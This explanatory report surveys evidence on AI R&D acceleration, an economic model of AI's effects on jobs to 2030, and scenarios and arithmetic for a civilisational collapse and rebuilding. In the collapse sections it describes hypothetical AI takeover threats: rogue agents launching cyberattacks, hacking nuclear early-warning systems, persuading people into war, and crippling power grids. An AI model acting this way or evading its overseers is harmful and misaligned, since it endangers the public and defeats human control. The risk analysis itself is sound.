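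Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported the company's figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

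A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This does not quite contradict DeepMind's index, which measures how good the models are and had not accelerated in the October figures. AI could be doing more of the work while total progress stays constant, if improvements from other sources are becoming harder to find. The interview may also reflect newer models than the October figures. But the index is better evidence of pace than an executive's account of why the models are improving.

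The evidence for acceleration also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit the old trend apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are added. If so, governments that test only public models will learn of a speed-up late.

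Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027. The comparison is loose, because that scenario tracks progress in algorithms and METR used a capability index. A doubling of pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. To show that one had begun, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising over several generations of models, mainly because of AI rather than extra spending.

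### The fall in pretraining loss

Another measure comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

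OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40 per cent. Abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that OpenAI calls transformative appeared when loss fell below 0.8, which corresponds to a probability above 45 per cent. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at each of these seemingly small drops in loss.

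Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which give the loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

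Loss measures only pretraining, and much of the progress before 2026 came from later stages of training, so this does not mean that AI as a whole progressed seven times as fast. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, mainly because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. AI was therefore improving rapidly by other means during the slow period on the graph, which makes the later acceleration look larger than it was for AI as a whole.

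OpenAI might also have been catching up after a delay. A commenter called gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the change is measurement error, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its test sample is small.

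Most of the fall in loss is probably real, since new abilities arrived with it. But it covers less than a year at one company, and if it was a one-time recovery, it would soon end. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead expects progress to continue, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the fall will be much harder to explain as catching up.

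### Output, productivity and jobs so far

In the economic statistics, the effect of building AI is large and the effect of using it is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The investment boom is set to be among the largest in American peacetime history, but most of the money is spent on imports, which don't count towards GDP. The gain is about 0.6 per cent if the accompanying stock market boom is included.

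Neither number measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no customer ever uses it well. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". That fits the slow view, although factory electrification shows that productivity can stay flat for decades and then rise quickly.

AI use is spreading among firms, but those that use it still apply it to only some tasks, and to only some instances of each. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). These firms tended to be larger and accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Korinek and colleagues call the effects on the labour market so far "relatively muted". Evidence is mixed on whether AI has hurt starting wages in the occupations most exposed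 to it.

### An economic model of the years to 2030

Korinek and colleagues modeled how different rates of AI progress would affect output, pay and employment by the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects, and the model's starting estimate of how much work AI affects comes from data on the use of Anthropic's own product, Claude. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own.

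The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as one review. A scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, and how much it lowers the cost each time. In mid-2026, AI affects tasks that make up about 14 per cent of human work, and people use it in about 10 per cent of instances of those tasks, or about 1.4 per cent of all human work.

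In the middle scenario, "substantial change", AI affects 30 per cent of work by 2030 and people use it for 40 per cent of that work, or 12 per cent of all work. Where people use it, the logarithm of the cost falls by 0.45, a cut of about 36 per cent. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of income, so productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 per cent. Output rises by more because higher returns attract investment in computers and other capital.

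Firms then assign each instance to labour or capital, whichever costs less. If a worker uses AI to review a contract faster, the work still belongs to labour. If AI does the whole review, the money that used to pay the reviewer goes to the owners of the machines, even when the firm saves very little. Automation can therefore greatly reduce labour's share of income while adding little to output. The scenarios also allow for new human tasks. In the middle scenario, people gain one new task for every four they lose.

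The next step depends on how readily customers buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The model sets it at 0.5. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a contract review to a quarter, relative to everything else. Clients would then buy only twice as many reviews, so their total spending on reviews would fall by half. They would spend more of their money on work that AI has not made cheaper, including tasks that still need people. Human work would become the bottleneck, which would protect part of its value. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. Above 1, spending would shift towards the tasks that AI makes cheap, and labour's share would lose this protection.

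Finally, the model covers how displaced workers find jobs. It divides occupations into two groups. About 62 per cent of employees do cognitive work, which here means management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as electricians and care assistants, do work that AI does not directly affect. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their pay adjusts slowly, closing half of the gap in a year, and firms lay off the people they no longer want at the current wage. Those people look for work in both groups, but moving to a different kind of work takes time, so searching in the other group is normally only 17 per cent as effective as searching in their own. The middle scenario lowers this to 8 per cent and the extreme one to 4 per cent, because many people would be trying to switch at once.

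These steps give the results below. The last column uses answers from a survey of American adults.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
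| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Under modest change, the economy gains about ten extra months of ordinary growth over four years, and almost nobody would notice the effect in the labour market. Under substantial change, the economy grows faster than at the peak of the dot-com boom in 1999, when growth reached 4.7 per cent. Labour's share of national income falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

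In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, does nine tenths of that work without a person, and creates no new human tasks. GDP is about 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is 45 per cent instead of 60, so total labour income is almost unchanged and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while electricians and other workers in short supply earn a third more than they would have without AI.

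A government could afford to compensate the cognitive workers who lose income. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. No country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Kulveit and colleagues raised the problem of whether a state would make them once it no longer relied much on workers' taxes. The model does not include politics, so it cannot be used to settle that question.

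The headline unemployment rate also depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive wages could fall freely in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 per cent, but their wages would be 42 per cent below the path without AI. If wages hardly moved, 24 per cent would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues assume a speed of adjustment between these cases and acknowledge that economists do not agree on the right one. The prediction that cognitive workers would suffer in this scenario is therefore safer than any estimate of how many would lose their jobs.

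The supply of capital matters almost as much. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but it would end up 9.2 per cent lower if investors were much slower to provide new computers and buildings. So a prolonged shortage of chips or electricity could make AI worse for workers as a whole, even though it would also slow output growth.

### What American adults expect

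Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. Of the respondents, 52 per cent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. 39 per cent thought AI would make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, and 40 per cent thought it never would.

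The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of the work it could do. Respondents also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three in normal times. The resulting economy looks much like the substantial scenario, the economists' middle case, but this offers little reassurance because the answers varied enormously. About 30 per cent expected AI to save no time on suitable tasks, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed to run the model.

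The survey measures what people expect. It cannot show how fast AI will advance, but it is relevant to how society will respond. If most people expect changes about as large as those in the substantial scenario, few households will have prepared for the extreme one.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list their model's main omissions. The model leaves out falling demand, so laid-off workers who cut their spending do not cause further layoffs. It also leaves out business cycles, financial crises, politics and catastrophes, and it assumes that robots do not advance rapidly. These omissions keep the arithmetic manageable, but they leave no way for job losses to bring down an institution in the model.

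The model cannot show how high unemployment would affect the rest of the economy or politics. In its extreme scenario, 11.9 per cent of the workforce is unemployed. In a real economy, many of those people would stop eating out and some would miss mortgage payments, so restaurants would lay off staff and banks would lose money. Income tax receipts would fall just as benefit claims rose, and voters might turn to a party that promised to stop AI altogether. In the model, restaurants belong to the other group of occupations, which keeps hiring and raising pay. The model has no banks or elections, the government's budget never runs short, and the labour market always moves back towards full employment, although slowly.

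The model therefore cannot show an economic shock turning into institutional breakdown, however extreme the inputs, so its results should not count as evidence that such a breakdown is unlikely. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, one of these missing mechanisms, lost spending, cancels almost all of the expected growth. The model also omits effective government responses, such as early benefits or retraining.

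Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their projections, which shields manual work from automation. Much of the gain for workers outside the cognitive group comes from their scarcity, and machines that could wire a house or care for a patient would make them less scarce. The projections end in 2030 largely for this reason.

The model is of limited use in the argument about takeoff because new ideas in it do not automate further tasks, so it cannot produce an explosion. Recursive self-improvement can only be included as a starting assumption that AI becomes more productive. In the model, AI raises output, a larger economy spends more on research, and the research produces more ideas, but physical tasks still slow this process. Even in the extreme scenario, it adds only 0.6 per cent to the stock of ideas by 2030. That small increase is therefore not evidence against the forecasters who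 expect an explosion. Even the extreme scenario's 15 per cent growth is far below the 85 per cent a year in *AI 2040*.

### Why small effects so far fit two very different futures

The economic data may be muted because AI's effects are modest, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect for the next few years, or because those effects are at the beginning of a steep rise. Korinek and colleagues find that the data cannot yet distinguish between these explanations, because all three scenarios start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and follow S-shaped curves that diverge slowly at first.

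The paper's formulas let us calculate how slowly. The figures below give the share of pre-AI human work that AI takes part in.

| Date | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the resulting difference in economy-wide productivity is only about half a per cent, which a change in interest rates or a swing in trade could easily hide. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so a calm labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about which path the economy is on.

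This argument can be tested only if it includes a date, because almost any disappointing figures could be the start of an exponential rise. If AI's share of work were still near 2 per cent at the start of 2028, the extreme scenario would be wrong, at least about the timing. Korinek and colleagues think the direction may become clearer within a year or two.

Measures of AI use should give an earlier signal than unemployment, which rises only after firms have reorganised and laid people off. By early 2028, AI's share of work would be more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The current estimates are rough. The figure for affected tasks comes from how people used Claude in late 2025, and the figure for how often they use AI was adjusted from a survey of firms. A regular official survey of how much work people do with AI on each task would cost very little compared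 with the policies that depend on its results. Under the extreme scenario, a finance ministry that waited for a clear rise in unemployment would have perhaps two years to set up a system of transfers as large as Social Security and Medicare.

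## How AI could lead to a collapse that people survive

Advanced AI could lead to a collapse that some people survive. People who discuss the dangers of AI often consider only the better and worse outcomes, in which humanity stays in control and prospers or AI kills everyone. A collapse could come during a hard landing, before anyone has built superintelligence, or decades later, when the most dangerous period seems to be over.

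### Why many disasters would leave survivors

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human is much harder than destroying an industrial society. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that even the worst engineered disease would be unlikely to reach remote islanders, Antarctic researchers and submarine crews, and that a few people might be genetically resistant to it.

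Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could have billions of years to carry out its plans. It adds that past genocides show whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology. Both arguments can be right, because a war or a pandemic eventually ends and a successful takeover might not. A survivable collapse is therefore more likely to follow from people misusing AI or from a failed AI takeover than from a successful one.

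### Four routes to a collapse

MacAskill describes four ways a society with advanced AI could still fall back by a century or more. An engineered pandemic is among the most plausible. AI could enable many more people to design pathogens well before countries had built adequate protection. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* cites a RAND report which found that AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, although in the report's scenario people still carry out the attack. To measure how much AI helps an attacker, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who use ordinary tools. A model that answers biology questions well may help much less in a laboratory.

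Nuclear war is the second route. A large war could kill billions of people, partly through famine as smoke blocked sunlight, but parts of the Southern Hemisphere would probably escape the worst effects. An arms race driven by AI could leave countries with far bigger arsenals than today's. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that a future AI might hack into early-warning systems or persuade people to start a war. According to Gulf News, RAND's researchers concluded that strict safeguards in nuclear command systems made this impossible at present. They warned that it could become possible if governments made AI part of the decision to launch.

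A failed takeover attempt could also ruin the society that defeated it. AI systems might cripple electricity grids or provoke nuclear strikes before people, perhaps helped by loyal AI, regained control. Governments might do some of the damage themselves if cutting off the rogue systems' power was the only way to stop them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a crisis of this kind, in which participants played senior members of the American National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later. They identified attribution as a key need. A government that blamed a rival country during that week might start a war that the AI could not start itself. Like the AI Futures Project's war games, the exercise doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

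The last route is a slow decline. MacAskill imagines that humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI but has several frightening close calls, and an anti-technology movement wins a complete ban. He calls this a Butlerian backlash, a phrase that recalls the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Meanwhile, birth rates keep falling. Over centuries, industries close and skills disappear, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in societies that can no longer make advanced chips. When the population eventually recovers, it has to face AI again.

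This is the most speculative of the four. Groups that have many children would make up a growing share of the population, so the decline might stop by itself, and people would have generations to notice it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a country that stops training frontier models can still make chips and educate engineers.

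### How safeguards and recovery fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how each of several safeguards between a dangerous AI system and a collapse might fail. Designers give the system aims they did not intend. Testers miss a dangerous ability, or they find it and managers release the system anyway. Operators grant it wide access because that makes it more useful. Regulators act late, or hold back for fear that rivals will go ahead. Once the harm begins, warnings may not reach anyone with the authority to act, or the system may be running services that people depend on too much to switch off. Any one of these safeguards could stop the process if it worked. Misuse requires fewer failures, because an AI that helps a terrorist may be doing exactly what its user asks.

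The harm then has to spread. Services may fail together because they share a weakness, as in the earlier example of a hospital whose backups all run on the same AI model. One failure may also cause another, and the second can make the first harder to repair. For example, a power cut might shut down the telephone network, and repair crews who couldn't coordinate would take longer to restore power. Using equipment from different suppliers protects against a shared weakness, but stopping a chain of failures requires spare capacity and staff who can work by hand.

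Recovery can fail even if skilled people and equipment survive, because someone still has to send them where they are needed. Backup systems may also depend on the services they are supposed to replace. A hospital generator needs more fuel after a few days, and the fuel company needs roads, telephones and a way to take payment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no probabilities, but it says that anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain what would keep people from rebuilding, since a society that has not recovered after 50 years might still recover later.

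The paper also warns against treating the recovery rate as a measure of safety. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, and people would recover from eight in ten such catastrophes, the chance of a permanent loss is 2 per cent. If better defences then prevented three quarters of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the others, the recovery rate would fall from 80 to 67 per cent, but the chance of a permanent loss would halve to 1 per cent.

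### The arithmetic of a second attempt

A collapse after superintelligence arrives adds to existential risk even if everyone expects civilisation to recover. MacAskill's calculation of this Sisyphus risk starts with two probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that one run through the dangerous period ends in existential catastrophe. A run succeeds when people can reliably align even superintelligence. The second, q, is the chance that a society suffers a catastrophic setback after a successful run.

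If there can be only one setback, an existential catastrophe can happen in two ways. It can happen on the first run, with probability p. Otherwise society survives the first run (1 − p), suffers a setback (q), rebuilds, and meets catastrophe on the second run (p again). The total is

p + (1 − p)qp

and the second term is the Sisyphus risk. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* put the existential risk over a century at about one in six, or 17 per cent. MacAskill uses this figure for p and supposes that q is 10 per cent. The extra risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4 per cent.

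A second setback could follow the second run, and a third could follow that. Let E be the total risk at the start of any run. A setback returns society to the same position, where the total risk is E again, so E = p + (1 − p)qE. Solving for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The average number of runs is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q). The table below keeps p at 17 per cent and varies q.

| Chance of a setback (q) | Total risk, one possible rerun | Total risk, unlimited reruns | Average number of runs |
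|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.09 |
| 30% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.71 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 3.95 |

The possibility of repeating the dangerous period endlessly matters little unless setbacks are common. When q is very high, society keeps going through that period until one run goes wrong.

The calculation matters most for hazards that could easily cause a collapse but are unlikely to kill everyone. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that caused a setback after the arrival of superintelligence, and a 10 per cent existential risk on the rerun, the war would contribute another 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 0.6 per cent, six times Ord's figure.

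A collapse before superintelligence instead postpones the first run through the dangerous period and changes the conditions in which it takes place. Readers pointed out to MacAskill that the 100-year threshold in the definition of a catastrophic setback is only a rough guide. If society lost its aligned AI systems soon after building them, losing ten years of progress might require a rerun.

### What preserved knowledge would be worth

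The second run could be less risky than the first. If its risk is p₂, the Sisyphus term becomes (1 − p)qp₂, which can be used to estimate the value of an archive. Research on AI alignment exists mostly as digital files and in the experience of a few specialists, so a collapse could destroy nearly all of it. If an archive saved enough to cut the risk of the rerun from 17 to 12 per cent, total risk would fall by 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the chance of a setback from 10 to about 7 per cent would lower total risk by the same amount.

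That would be a very large benefit from a collection of printed papers, but the five-point reduction is an assumption. The archive has to last, and survivors have to find it and understand it. If the chance of all three were one in five, the expected benefit would fall to less than a tenth of a point. Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods without the archive, because some current ones closely resemble the methods that make AI capable.

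An archive could do harm by raising p₂ if survivors learned from it how to build powerful AI but not how to control it. The effect depends on the balance between these two kinds of knowledge, so a larger archive is not necessarily better.

### Preventing catastrophe or preventing setbacks

A government or charity with limited money may have to choose between reducing p and reducing q. With unlimited reruns, a small cut in p lowers total risk in proportion to 1 − q, while an equal cut in q lowers it in proportion to p(1 − p). Cutting q is therefore better only when p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, this requires q to be above 75 per cent. If p is 17 per cent, q must be above 86 per cent.

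The table shows how many times as much total risk falls when p drops by one percentage point as when q does.

| p | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 75% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Lowering p usually helps more than lowering q, because p applies to every run, including the first, while q matters only if there is another run. In MacAskill's example, lowering p by one point is worth about 6.4 times as much as lowering q by one point.

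These ratios leave out cost. If the same money could lower p by one percentage point or q by ten, lowering q would be better in that example. Comparing proportional cuts, such as reducing either probability by a tenth, may also be more realistic. With p at 17 per cent, a proportional cut to q is better than the same cut to p once q is above about 55 per cent.

Some policies lower one probability but raise the other. MacAskill suggests that if a single trusted coalition controlled the leading AI systems, fewer governments would be able to start a global war, so q would fall. But rivals might attack to stop the coalition from gaining control, and a bad government with that much power could make itself permanent. Both dangers would raise p. In the example above, adding one percentage point to p would cancel the benefit of reducing q from 10 to 3.6 per cent. MacAskill treats the argument as modest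 and does not claim that it settles how the world should govern AI.

### Whether superintelligence would prevent later disasters

The main objection to this calculation is that q might be close to zero. A society with aligned superintelligence could use it to detect new diseases, defend computer networks and enforce treaties. *Time of perils*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists similar reasons that the researcher Carl Shulman has given for expecting risk to fall: aligned AI would block misaligned AI, a stable policing system could ban weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.

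Robots would also help, because they don't catch diseases or need farms. A handful of AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of almost every profession. A pandemic would then be much less likely to set technology back by a century, so an assumed q of 10 per cent might be far too high.

MacAskill thinks this view is too optimistic about how quickly such protection would arrive. Several rival powers might have superintelligence, and none of them would let another's AI override its government. Better disease surveillance could arrive alongside cheaper biological weapons. Self-sufficient space settlements might take a long time to build even with advanced AI.

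The size of q therefore depends heavily on the time between the first aligned superintelligence and effective protection. If the chance of a setback were 0.5 per cent a year, q would be about 2.5 per cent for a five-year gap and nearly 10 per cent for a 20-year gap. The objection is a good reason to lower q, but it would remove the risk entirely only if protection arrived almost at once.

Lasting safety might never come, although the formulas assume that a society is secure for good once it has avoided both catastrophe and setback. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that existential risk will soon fall to a low level. If it stayed at 17 per cent a century, the chance of surviving another ten centuries would be only about 16 per cent. Society would then face much the same danger with or without a setback.

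### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody has measured p or q. The computer scientist Hussein Abbass told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", according to Prothom Alo. Ord also cautions, in a passage quoted in *Critical review of The Precipice*, that the 17 per cent total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least well understood.

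Expert surveys don't give a value for q either. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that, without further safeguards, more than 270 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent. They counted as a catastrophe anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, and the world has recovered from many disasters of that size.

MacAskill published the argument in December 2025 as a work in progress. He said he had gone from the basic idea to the draft in about a day by using AI wherever he could, and he invited readers to look for errors. One reader noticed that the draft was inconsistent about whether the first run ended with the invention of human-level AI or with the achievement of lasting security. MacAskill agreed that this was a mistake and said AI-assisted drafts often contain such slips.

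The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on q, which is a matter of judgement. With p at 17 per cent and one possible rerun, a q of 1 per cent adds 0.14 percentage points and a q of 30 per cent adds 4.2. The comparison between p and q is more reliable, because lowering p by a point has a larger effect than lowering q by a point across most of the plausible range.

### Whether the rerun would be safer

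Survivors would know that an earlier civilisation had built advanced AI and then collapsed, which might make them more careful. They would also have strong scientific and commercial reasons to study whatever records remained. But they might have weaker governments and fewer easily mined resources, and they could recover dangerous technologies without the safety practices that went with them.

MacAskill expects the second run to go worse. He thinks the present world is handling AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, and that a society starting again would probably be closer to average. If AI poses a 5 per cent existential risk now and would pose a 20 per cent risk on a rerun, a 10 per cent chance of a setback adds 1.9 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the original risk. Someone who thinks the present world is handling AI unusually badly would expect the second run to go better.

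Surviving the first run would also be evidence about the second. If alignment is either easy or impossible, and people don't know which, one success would prove that it is easy, and the rerun would carry no alignment risk. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be zero on every run or 34 per cent on every run, an average of 17 per cent. A society that survived once could conclude that the zero-risk case was more likely, and its estimate for the rerun would fall to about 13.5 per cent. The Sisyphus risk would drop from 1.4 to 1.1 points. Pandemics depend more on chance, so getting through one period without a disaster would be weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

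The formulas also leave out how good the future would be if people avoided catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this matters, and that reducing existential risk should not be the only priority for people who care about the long term. A rebuilt society might align its AI and still be much less free than today's democracies. MacAskill suspects that a collapse's effect on how good the future is could matter at least as much as the added risk of catastrophe, but he is unsure whether the rebuilt society would be better or worse.

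## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society

The calculations of Sisyphus risk assume that survivors of a collapse would eventually rebuild industry and then advanced AI. MacAskill thinks they would almost certainly regain today's technology, and puts the chance at "well over 95%" even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and left only 8 million. Kemp, in *Goliath's Curse*, is much gloomier, and expects a collapse of today's global society to be long-lasting and more dire than any before it. Penguin, which publishes the British edition, calls such a collapse probably irreversible in its description of the book. Only the claim of irreversibility contradicts MacAskill, because his estimate has no deadline and would include a recovery that took 10,000 years.

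### How many survivors would be enough

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* makes the most detailed optimistic case. Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of almost all the world's food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems for more than six months, and considers three catastrophes that might cause one.

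| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks the chance of extinction exceeds 50% only if the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. A population needs perhaps 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to recover.

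Leftover food and supplies would keep some people alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm. But they might fail to learn. More than 100 fit, well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. However, between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had usable land and tools, at least 50 million people would know how to feed themselves.

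Survivors would also be scattered, so one drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people it is 45 per cent, and with eight groups of a million it is 92 per cent. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups this large would be so likely to die out.

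Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of something that wiped out every group, such as a climate in which nobody could grow food, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were.

Survival is also much easier than recovery. A few thousand people could repopulate the Earth, but they could not staff a steelworks and the mines, railways and schools it depends on. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that populations do not automatically grow back after a disaster and that technological progress depends on having enough people. If they are right, a small society could survive for thousands of years without industrialising. Rodriguez expects the population to grow faster than it did in early human history, because much of the medicine that saves the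 most lives is simple. Survivors who knew that germs cause disease could boil water, dig latrines, make soap, and treat severe diarrhoea with a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water.

### Scrap metal and salvaged machines

Survivors would have materials that early toolmakers did not. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that people have moved metal from the ground to the surface without using it up. After 1,000 years, the corroded frame of a skyscraper would still be a rich ore, and survivors could smelt it with methods from the 1600s.

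Salvaged tools could save even more time than salvaged metal. Engineers needed 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screw thread, but according to Rodriguez, a single lead screw (the long threaded rod that guides the cutting tool on a lathe) can help make many more. People have also improvised equipment. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators, and in the 1980s a machinist made an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

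These successes all happened in a world that still had industry. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore and made the plastic, and the toaster worked for 30 seconds. The foundation's director, Alexander Rose, adds that the ruins of Egypt and Rome were of little use without a society to maintain them.

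Some modern technologies would be out of reach for a long time. Solar panels need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips, and Dartnell doubts that a society could produce such silicon without already having plenty of energy. Mirrors that focus sunlight on a boiler are much easier to build. Some chemicals would be harder to make than they were the first time. Industry uses sulphuric acid to make fertiliser and batteries. The acid is made from sulphur, and miners have already taken most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, by a more difficult process.

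### Coal, oil and charcoal

If society collapsed in the next few decades, survivors would still have plenty of coal close to the surface, including in China and Russia. The best-known objection to an industrial recovery, that people have already burned the easy fossil fuels, is therefore weak, although Dartnell largely agrees with it for oil. Rodriguez points out that one American surface coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could not match that output without the mine's machinery, but they could reach the coal with much simpler tools.

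It would be stronger after another century or two of mining, or for survivors who lived far from a coalfield. Dartnell wrote a 2015 essay that assumed there was no coal left. According to the Long Now Foundation, his answer to whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

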